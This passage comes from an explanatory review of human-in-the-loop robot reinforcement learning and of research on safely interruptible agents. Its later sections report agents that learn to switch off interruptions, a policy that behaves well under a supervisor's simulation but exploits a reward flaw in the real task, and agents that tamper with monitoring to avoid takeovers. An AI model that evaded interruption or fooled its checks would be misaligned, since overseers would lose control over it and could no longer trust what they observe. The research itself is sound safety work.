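With the weakest expert, HG-DAgger scored 11.9. A policy that only copied the ten initial expert recordings scored 44.5, so learning from this expert's corrections was worse than ignoring them. RLIF scored 102.9 with the same expert, but only 19.1 when the takeovers came at random. The expert was equally unskilled in both cases, so the useful information must have come from when the expert took over.

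Timing mattered less in a hopping task. When the expert scored about 15, RLIF reached 108.0 with well-timed takeovers and 75.1 with random ones. Every run began with some expert recordings, and the agent may have learned part of what it needed from those.

Luo and colleagues then made the judgement worse. On the walking task, the weakest expert's agent fell from 102.9 with a good judge to 66.8 with a mediocre one and 33.6 with a bad one. The strongest expert's agent scored 78.9 with the bad judge, which was lower than the weakest expert's agent scored with the good judge, though the strongest expert's results varied enormously between runs.

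A person could not compare the values of two actions at every step, as the program did. But RLIF also worked with a human operator, who used a 3D mouse to correct a robot arm as it learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. Training began with five imperfect demonstrations. The arm reached 100 per cent success in 20 minutes, including resets and computing time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success. Each success rate is based on only 20 trials.

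### When the timing is inconsistent

People are not consistent about when they would step in. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when to take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. All the videos showed failures, so the test does not measure false alarms.

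RLIF did badly when these researchers used it to teach a real robot to insert a USB plug. They suspect that the operator, whose view was partly blocked, stepped in late or at the wrong moments. Their system, GAINS, keeps RLIF's penalty and adds a reward of 10 for success. Its critic estimates the range of total rewards that could follow an action, not just the average. The agent considers several movements and picks the one with the highest average over roughly the worst 70 per cent of outcomes.

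Suppose one movement always leads to a total of 6, while another leads to 10 or 3 equally often, depending on whether the operator steps in. The second has the higher average, 6.5, but it averages only 5 over the worst 70 per cent of its outcomes. The agent compares movements by that second figure, so it chooses the first movement.

In a simulated box-arranging task, people decided when to step in and a program supplied the corrections, which isolated the effect of timing. GAINS succeeded in 94 per cent of trials, which the researchers report as a 44 per cent improvement over RLIF. Removing its cautious choice of movements reduced success by 13.4 per cent and led to more safety violations. The same caution could make a mistaken takeover harder to overcome, because the agent avoids whatever led people to take over before.

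### The "error curse"

When a person gives advice instead of taking over, how much harm a mistake does depends on where the advice enters the agent. Yu and colleagues compared four methods. Action biasing adds a bonus to the recommended action when the agent chooses, and control sharing sometimes replaces the agent's choice with the person's. Reward shaping adds the advice to the reward, and Q augmentation adds it to the agent's value estimates.

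Researchers first tested these methods on a simulated cart that balances a pole by moving left or right. With only two actions, advice that is right half the time is no better than chance. When a simulated adviser gave such advice at every step, all four methods did much worse than an agent without advice, and control sharing never settled on a policy. At 51 per cent accuracy, reward shaping did slightly better than no advice. But when the researchers gave the advice ten times the weight, even a few errors badly harmed reward shaping and Q augmentation.

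Ten volunteers then advised agents playing Pac-Man, mostly early in training and on about one step in a hundred. Action biasing worked well, but occasional wrong advice could bias what the agent learned, which the researchers call the "error curse". To address this, they combined the four methods. A program picked one method for each episode, favouring those that had earned more reward so far. It also updated its ratings of the other three according to how likely each was to have chosen the same actions.

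The mixture learned better than any single method. It used action biasing most often, but the researchers credit its occasional early use of reward shaping and Q augmentation with limiting the harm from errors. This is plausible because those two methods affect the agent's choices less directly, but the researchers did not test it by varying the volunteers' errors. When volunteers advised the agent on the pole task, the four separate methods were only slightly better than ordinary Q-learning.

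### Advice with a stated level of doubt

People often know when they are unsure, so an agent could give less weight to advice they doubt. Dagenais and David tested this in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), using a 12 × 12 grid with holes to avoid and one goal. Before the agent started, an adviser rated some squares from −2 to +2. The method divides each rating into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and combines these with the agent's initial probabilities for moving to that square.

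With four possible moves, each starts at 25 per cent. If only one of them receives advice, the formulas give these probabilities for it:

| Stated uncertainty | After a rating of +2 | After a rating of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 22% |

If an adviser wrongly rejects a square with complete confidence, the agent starts with no chance of moving there and discovering the mistake. An uncertainty of 0.2 leaves an 8 per cent chance of moving there, so the agent can still discover the mistake and recover.

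Over 10,000 episodes, with one point for each success, an agent without advice collected an average of 698 points. An agent with advice on 10 per cent of the squares collected 9,768 points when the stated uncertainty was 0, 6,121 at 0.4 and 1,126 at 0.8. At uncertainties of 0.6 and above, the difference from the agent without advice was not statistically significant.

The experiment measured how much an agent loses by discounting good advice, because the adviser was a researcher who knew the whole map and the uncertainty was set artificially. The results therefore do not show that stating uncertainty protects an agent from bad advice. The advice came before the first episode, so the method would need changes before a person could use it during an episode.

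### Sorting good corrections from bad

A robot operator's corrections can be good in one part of a task and poor in another. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, operators moved consistently when picking up a decorative knot but varied much more when they had to be precise. The paper's system, SiLRI, makes the robot copy the operator closely where the operator is consistent and lets it rely more on its own value estimates elsewhere. During training, SiLRI reached a stable 100 per cent success rate at hanging the knot on a hook, while HG-DAgger fell to 40 per cent as poor corrections accumulated.

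Three other systems from 2026 use different ways to limit the harm from poor corrections.

**ROVE.** People find humanoid robots especially hard to steer, so the quality of their corrections varies. *ROVE* separates an operator's adjusting movements from the recovery itself. It also estimates how good the outcome could be from each situation, giving more weight to the better outcomes in the data. Suppose half the recoveries from a dropped eraser take 20 more steps and half take 100, and each step subtracts one point. The average would be −60. *ROVE* weights outcomes better than its estimate at 0.7 and worse ones at 0.3, which gives −44. A slow recovery is then 56 points below the estimate instead of 40, and a fast one is still 24 points above it.

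The program uses these estimates to label the best 30 per cent of 16-step stretches as good and the rest as bad, whether a person or the robot was in control. The policy learns from both groups, and the label steers it towards the good behaviour when it works alone. Over three rounds of practice and correction, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent for erasing a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent for putting bread into a toaster. With HG-DAgger, the robot did worse on both tasks than before the corrections, and it often hesitated.

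**OHP-RL.** Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a preference between the person's action and the one it replaced. The policy moves towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one, by an amount that depends on a gate:

gate = σ( Q(s, a_person) − Q(s, a_policy) )

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the critic rates the two actions equally, the gate is 0.5. The gate rises towards 1 if the critic rates the person's action higher, and falls towards 0 if it rates the policy's current action higher. In situations where nobody has stepped in, training pushes the gate towards 0. On a task where the robot had to press a bell from above, the full method succeeded every time, compared with 76 per cent of the time when the gate was fixed at 0.5.

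Mo and colleagues also deliberately made the corrections worse. While a robot was learning to move a sandbag, the operator steered it away from danger but not towards the goal. The success rate fell from 68 to 52 per cent with OHP-RL and from 66 to 30 per cent with SiLRI. This is direct evidence, though from only one task, that treating corrections as preferences can make a robot less dependent on the quality of those corrections.

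*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human successes as a minimum standard. A separate value network learns from demonstrations, takeovers that ended in success, and marked failures. Training penalises the robot's main critic for valuing the action learned from human successes below this standard, but not for valuing it above. A takeover also lowers the ratings of up to ten of the robot's preceding steps, whereas RLIF penalises only the last one.

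A second component, the "human action fence", marks out the actions close to what people have done in similar situations. Training pulls the policy back when it goes outside the fence, but within it the policy can move towards higher-value actions without a penalty for departing from the human example. On a cable-routing task, the success rate after 70 minutes was 45 per cent with an imitation penalty added inside the fence and 90 per cent without it, though each version was run only once.

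The fence itself can hinder the robot. It raised success on four of five tasks, but on the fifth, gear assembly, removing it raised success from 95 to 100 per cent of trials and cut the time taken by about half. The fence might also exclude a good strategy that no person had tried, leaving the robot little chance of learning it.

### Why HIL-SERL's scores vary so much

All of these systems except ROVE looked far better than HIL-SERL in at least some of their developers' tests. ROVE's developers did not compare it with HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test trial in the original paper, but later studies, each using its own tasks, got very different results.

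| New system | Task | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | New system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLRI | Closing a bin | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| SiLRI | Picking up a spoon | 47% | 87% | 87% |
| SiLRI | Pushing a T-shaped block | 27% | 53% | 67% |
| SiLRI | Hanging a knot | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| OHP-RL | Pressing a bell | 98% | 64% | 100% |
| OHP-RL | Pushing a ball | 36% | 26% | 70% |
| OHP-RL | Moving a sandbag | 16% | 12% | 68% |
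| ReF-HIL | Pushing a T-shaped block | 17% | 87% | 100% |
| ReF-HIL | Unscrewing a cap | 2% | 77% | 100% |
| ReF-HIL | Assembling a gear | 7% | 38% | 95% |
| ReF-HIL | Inserting a plug | 0% | 5% | 92% |
| ReF-HIL | Routing two cables | 0% | 5% | 95% |

Part of the difference comes from the setup. In the SiLRI tests, objects could move up to 30 centimetres along each axis, compared with less than 10 in earlier work, and the gripper could rotate freely. Tripling all three dimensions makes the space to explore 27 times as large, before counting rotation. SiLRI's developers say this is why HIL-SERL learned more slowly than HG-DAgger.

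Training time may matter too. ReF-HIL reached 90 per cent success in 18 to 63 minutes, while most of the original HIL-SERL skills took 1 to 2.5 hours. If the later studies stopped training every method once the new one had succeeded, HIL-SERL may have needed longer. Developers usually know how to get the best from their own system, and those in the later studies had to adapt HIL-SERL to different robots.

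The operator's influence is harder to isolate. The SiLRI and ReF-HIL studies both included pushing a T-shaped block, and HG-DAgger succeeded 53 per cent of the time in one and 87 per cent in the other, but the robot, the workspace and the people all differed. The SiLRI study also compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps to push the block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. After an hour of training, HG-DAgger averaged 63 per cent success across the two operators, with a wide spread, while SiLRI stayed near 74 per cent. This suggests that imitation depends more on the operator's skill than SiLRI does, but two people are too few to be sure, and the comparison did not include HIL-SERL.

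Slow exploration or too little training time is more likely than poor corrections to be the main reason for HIL-SERL's lowest scores. HG-DAgger copies corrections directly, so bad ones should hurt it most. But it hung the knot in 53 per cent of trials and unscrewed the cap in 77 per cent, while HIL-SERL almost never succeeded at either. The operators' movements must therefore have been good enough to learn from.

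## Does being overruled distort what the agent learns?

Even an operator who is always right can mislead an agent. If every takeover of the memory-card robot is necessary and every correction works, the robot still has to learn from attempts it did not complete by itself, and with some learning rules it learns the wrong lesson from them.

### A robot that learns to stay indoors

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying now earns an average of 0.5, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

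Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the aim as building agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

Part of the solution is to have an interruption temporarily replace the agent's actions without changing its observations or rewards. The agent's records then look as if the agent itself decided to stop. Whether it learns correctly from them depends on its learning rule.

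### An example worked by hand

In an invented example, a robot moves around six squares, with a wall between the corridor and the square below it.

| Start | Corridor | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Detour 1 | Detour 2 | Detour 3 |

Reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The robot can also choose "stop", which ends the attempt. With a discount factor of 0.9, a first step into the corridor is worth 0.9, because the goal is one step further on. A first step onto the detour is worth 0.9³, or 0.729, so the corridor is the better route. But people walk through the corridor, and half the time someone presses a button that forces the robot to stop there.

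Q-learning bases the value of a step on the best action available next. In the corridor, the best action is to continue to the goal, which is worth 1 whether or not the robot was allowed to do it this time, so the step into the corridor keeps its value of 0.9.

Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. The target is 0.9 × 1 if the robot goes on and 0.9 × 0 if the button stops it. The average is 0.45, which is less than 0.729, so the robot learns to take the detour.

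Orseau and Armstrong's remedy, Safe Sarsa, ignores the forced action and uses one drawn from the robot's own policy.

| Learning rule | Next action it uses after a forced stop | Value of corridor | Value of detour | Route learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one (go on) | 0.9 | 0.729 | Corridor |
| Sarsa | The forced one (stop) | 0.45 | 0.729 | Detour |
| Safe Sarsa | The policy's own choice (go on) | 0.9 | 0.729 | Corridor |

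These figures leave out the robot's occasional random moves, but Q-learning needs them to reach the right answer. If someone stopped the robot every time it entered the corridor, it would never discover that the next square is the goal. Its estimate of the value of going on would stay at zero, and Q-learning would choose the detour too.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof therefore requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. Interruptions can become more frequent, but only slowly. In one schedule that works, after n visits to a square the robot moves randomly with probability 1/√n and is interrupted with probability at most 1 − 1/√n. After 100 visits, the chance of a random move is 10 per cent and the chance of an interruption is at most 90 per cent. After 10,000 visits, the figures are 1 and 99 per cent. The chance that the robot is left alone and also tries a particular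 action shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is slow enough for it to keep trying every action indefinitely.

The proof also assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and covers only long-run behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any predictable environment a computer could simulate. They did not settle whether methods that search directly for a good policy, without learning values, can be made safely interruptible.

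### When the action is not the one the agent chose

An agent's action can also change because a motor is faulty or because a safety filter blocks a movement. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover all these cases with one model. The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task, a Markov decision process, consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the rewards and the discount factor. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds one function:

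P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π

In the corridor, P_A gives "stop" a probability of 0.5 even if the policy always chooses to go on. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulator before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt worked out how four algorithms behave in the long run, then trained each on small tasks. The four include Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa; Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary form of Sarsa; and evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and favour those that collect the most reward.

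| Algorithm | What it takes into account | Switched off interruptions? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The task without modifications | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The task without modifications | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Modifications at later steps, but not at the current one | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | All modifications that affect reward | Yes | No |

The results for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa again require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa may never settle on a policy, because in some tasks its equations have no solution.

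The third column comes from a grid that Leike and colleagues designed. The agent has an even chance of being stopped on its way to the goal, but can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button. Q-learning did not press the button, as the theory predicts. Virtual Sarsa mostly didn't either, although some of its runs switched between strategies.

In the whisky task, drinking from a bottle on the agent's path gives a small reward but replaces 90 per cent of the agent's later actions with random ones. The algorithms that ignored interruptions also ignored this damage. Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications to its actions even though it learns on-policy, from its own policy's choices. This contradicts an earlier suggestion by Leike and colleagues that whether an algorithm ignores modifications depends on whether it learns off-policy.

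A designer can often choose which modifications the agent ignores by choosing what the program records. Q-learning ignores a modification if the program records the action that was carried out. If the program records the action the agent chose, Q-learning treats the modification as part of the environment, and the agent learns to avoid the whisky. Similarly, if a program stored a robot arm's proposed push with the result of the operator's correction, the arm would learn that the push works. HIL-SERL stores the operator's movement instead.

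In another task, the reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit. A supervisor first simulated the agent's policy and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw in simulation. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did so and were caught. Their average reward was −2.6 per attempt, by the task's published numbers. Evolution strategies earned 2.7 with a policy that behaved well in the simulation but not in the real task. Langlois and Everitt say the low-scoring agents are arguably preferable, because the supervisor can see that the reward is wrong.

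They also tried REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly towards actions that earned more reward. It behaved differently from the other four methods, and they did not work out its long-run behaviour. Leike and colleagues state that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible without modification. This gap is significant because developers train many language-model agents with these methods.

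### Undeserved credit for a rescued attempt

Like Virtual Sarsa, HIL-SERL's critic uses a target based on a movement that the current policy might make next, whoever is steering. In theory, takeovers should therefore not distort its estimates, provided the robot tries its own movements in every situation. But the operator takes over where those movements look likely to fail, so the critic has few records of them there. It has to estimate their value from similar movements, including the operator's, which worked.

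Suppose the arm tilts the card, and 25 steps later the operator has straightened it and pushed it in. With a discount factor of 0.98, the success is worth 0.98²⁵, or about 0.60, when discounted back to the tilt. If the robot could recover from such a tilt by itself only one time in ten, the tilt should have a value of about 0.06. A critic that credits the tilt with the full success will overestimate its value tenfold, and training will push the policy towards repeating the mistake.

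Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in after progress has stalled, so correcting only the value of the last step would miss much of the problem.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the overestimate in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. In attempts the operator rescued, HIL-SERL's critic gave the robot's poor stretches value estimates 0.02 to 0.11 above the discounted reward that followed. That reward includes the effect of the rescue, so the critic probably overestimated what the robot could do alone by more than this.

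Their system, PACT, adds a correction to HIL-SERL:

1. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1.
2. After a rescued attempt, the program looks for the last place before the takeover where estimated progress fell by more than 0.045 within four steps. It marks the stretch from there until progress recovers or the operator steps in.
3. It compares the critic's values for the robot's movement and the operator's at the moment of the takeover. If the robot's is higher, the critic is wrong by at least that difference.
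4. It subtracts the difference from the critic's targets in the marked stretch, in full at the end and by only 5 per cent at the start, where the evidence against the robot's actions is weaker.

If the critic assigns 0.6 to the robot's push and 0.5 to the operator's correction, the last marked step loses 0.1, the middle one about 0.02 and the first 0.005. PACT also trains the policy directly towards the operator's movement and away from its own.

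| Average over five real-robot tasks | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Intervention rate | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 80.7 minutes | 63.0 minutes |

The largest gain was on the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where success rose from 10 to 62.5 per cent. To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers trained the robot for 30 minutes to insert a block. It succeeded in 90 per cent of trials with both changes, 80 per cent without the direct training of the policy and 60 per cent without the correction to the critic. This supports the idea that misplaced credit had been slowing the robot's learning.

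It is less clear that PACT subtracts the right amount. Its values for the poor stretches were 0.04 to 0.15 below the reward that followed. They should be somewhat lower, because the robot did not earn that reward alone, but nobody measured how often it would have recovered without help. The correction also does nothing if the critic already gives the operator's movement a higher value than the robot's, even if both values are too high. Because the progress network relies on progress being steady, it can mark the wrong steps in tasks that require going back or repeating a movement.

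A simpler remedy is to use an attempt's outcome to judge only what the robot did after the last takeover. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with a two-armed robot in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*. Their system learns to estimate the chance of success only from attempts the robot completed alone and, in other attempts, from the steps it took after the operator handed back control for the last time. If the operator finishes the task, the attempt is not used for this estimate. The system still treats the operator's movements as examples to copy.

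Over several rounds of training, the success rate rose from 36 to 92 per cent for putting a marker in a pouch and zipping it up, from 44 to 88 per cent for filling a paper bag, and from 12 to 38 per cent for packing snacks. The system also weights actions by how much they speed up the task, and the experiments do not show how much of the gain came from the rule about credit.

### Are long takeovers harmful?

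Luo and colleagues, who developed HIL-SERL, warn against persistently using long takeovers that end in success, particularly early in training. This advice is hard to reconcile with their own experiments, in which they say they began with long, sparse interventions while the policy was immature and moved to shorter ones as it improved.

The word "persistently" in their warning may explain part of the difference. A few long rescues at the start may do little harm if the robot soon gets to try the same situations alone, because its failures will then lower the values. Luo and colleagues may also have steered the robot a long way without finishing the task for it. They do not say which they did, and they did not compare takeovers of different lengths.

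An untrained robot does need long interventions, because after a short nudge it still cannot do the next step. Complete demonstrations are a less risky source of successes, because they contain no earlier mistakes by the robot that could get credit for the outcome. During practice, an operator can get a similar benefit by straightening the card and letting go just above the slot. If the robot then fails, the critic learns that the position does not yet have much value.

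Engineers can also prepare the critic before takeovers begin to affect it. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) describes a system that first learns from demonstrations, then collects data from the robot practicing alone before updating the policy further. Starting the critic with this data reduces unnecessary takeovers and early errors in the critic's value estimates, according to the paper.

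### Testing the agent without help

A robot's own skill can decline with little change in the success rate recorded while an operator helps. Suppose the robot would succeed alone in 60 of 100 attempts, and the operator takes over in the other 40 and saves 35 of them, for a recorded success rate of 95 per cent. If the robot's own rate then drops to 50 per cent and the operator saves the same share of the rest, the recorded rate is still about 94 per cent. Luo and colleagues make this point about the HG-DAgger policies in their comparison, whose true success rate was probably lower than the rate shown in the training curves.

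Leaving out the attempts with takeovers makes the error worse. In this example, the robot succeeded in all 60 attempts that the operator left alone, so its measured success rate would be 100%. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted attempts from the training data would introduce a similar bias.

A falling intervention rate is better evidence, but operators may also step in less because they are tired or trust the robot more. The reliable test is to stop training, vary the starting positions and let the robot work alone, counting any emergency stop as a failure. Repeating this test during training can show whether help has begun to hold the robot back, as AutoSERL's seems to have done in the drawer task.

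An agent that works well alone may do badly just after a person returns control. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, using simulated drones whose policies have a memory of recent events. When a pilot or safety system takes over, the memory keeps updating with the results of manoeuvres that the policy did not choose. After the handback, the memory held less usable information about the drone's surroundings, and the risk of collision rose. The policy's first poor actions then put the drone in a worse position, which affected the memory further.

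The drones were no longer learning, so the fault would not appear in a test of uninterrupted flights. Conrad and colleagues compared flights with and without an interruption, then redesigned the memory to account for who was in control. The best design reduced collisions after interruptions by 74 per cent and mission failures caused by interruptions by 69 per cent, without reducing performance on uninterrupted flights.

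### Should a takeover count against the agent?

RLIF penalises the agent whenever a person takes over, to teach it to avoid takeovers. Safe interruptibility seems to rule this out. In the corridor example, suppose the robot loses 1 point for a step that leads to a forced stop. Half of its steps into the corridor lead to one, so the value of that step under Q-learning falls by 0.5, from 0.9 to 0.4. Although Q-learning can ignore forced actions, the penalty changes the reward it learns from, so the robot now takes the detour.

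Whether a robot should learn to avoid being overruled depends on why the person stepped in. If the robot was driving carelessly and about to hit someone, it should learn to drive so that nobody needs to stop it. If someone wanted to cross, or the robot was due for maintenance, the takeover had nothing to do with its driving, and a penalty would teach it to avoid a good route. An operator who steps in for both kinds of reason could use two buttons, one that records a mistake and one that only pauses the robot.

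The penalty also relies on the agent having no way to avoid takeovers except by doing the task better. That is reasonable for an arm that can only move a memory card. An agent with access to files, messages or its own monitoring software may have other ways to make a takeover less likely, and the penalty would encourage those too. For such an agent, indifference to being stopped is the safer aim, and developers can correct its mistakes through the task reward.

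Indifference is hard to guarantee for a large neural network, so developers also need controls that work without it. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from an international meeting on AI safety, includes interruptibility among its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Under this principle, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should not be able to tamper with these controls. The report recommends that developers build the controls outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. The controls should make it possible to redirect an agent without ending the whole job, and to slow, pause or isolate it before shutting it down.

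Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for halting it and, where necessary, reversing its effects. The companion report also warns about approval fatigue, in which people who get too many confirmation requests start approving them without looking. It recommends matching human checks to how risky and reversible an action is, and relaxing them only once the agent has proved reliable.
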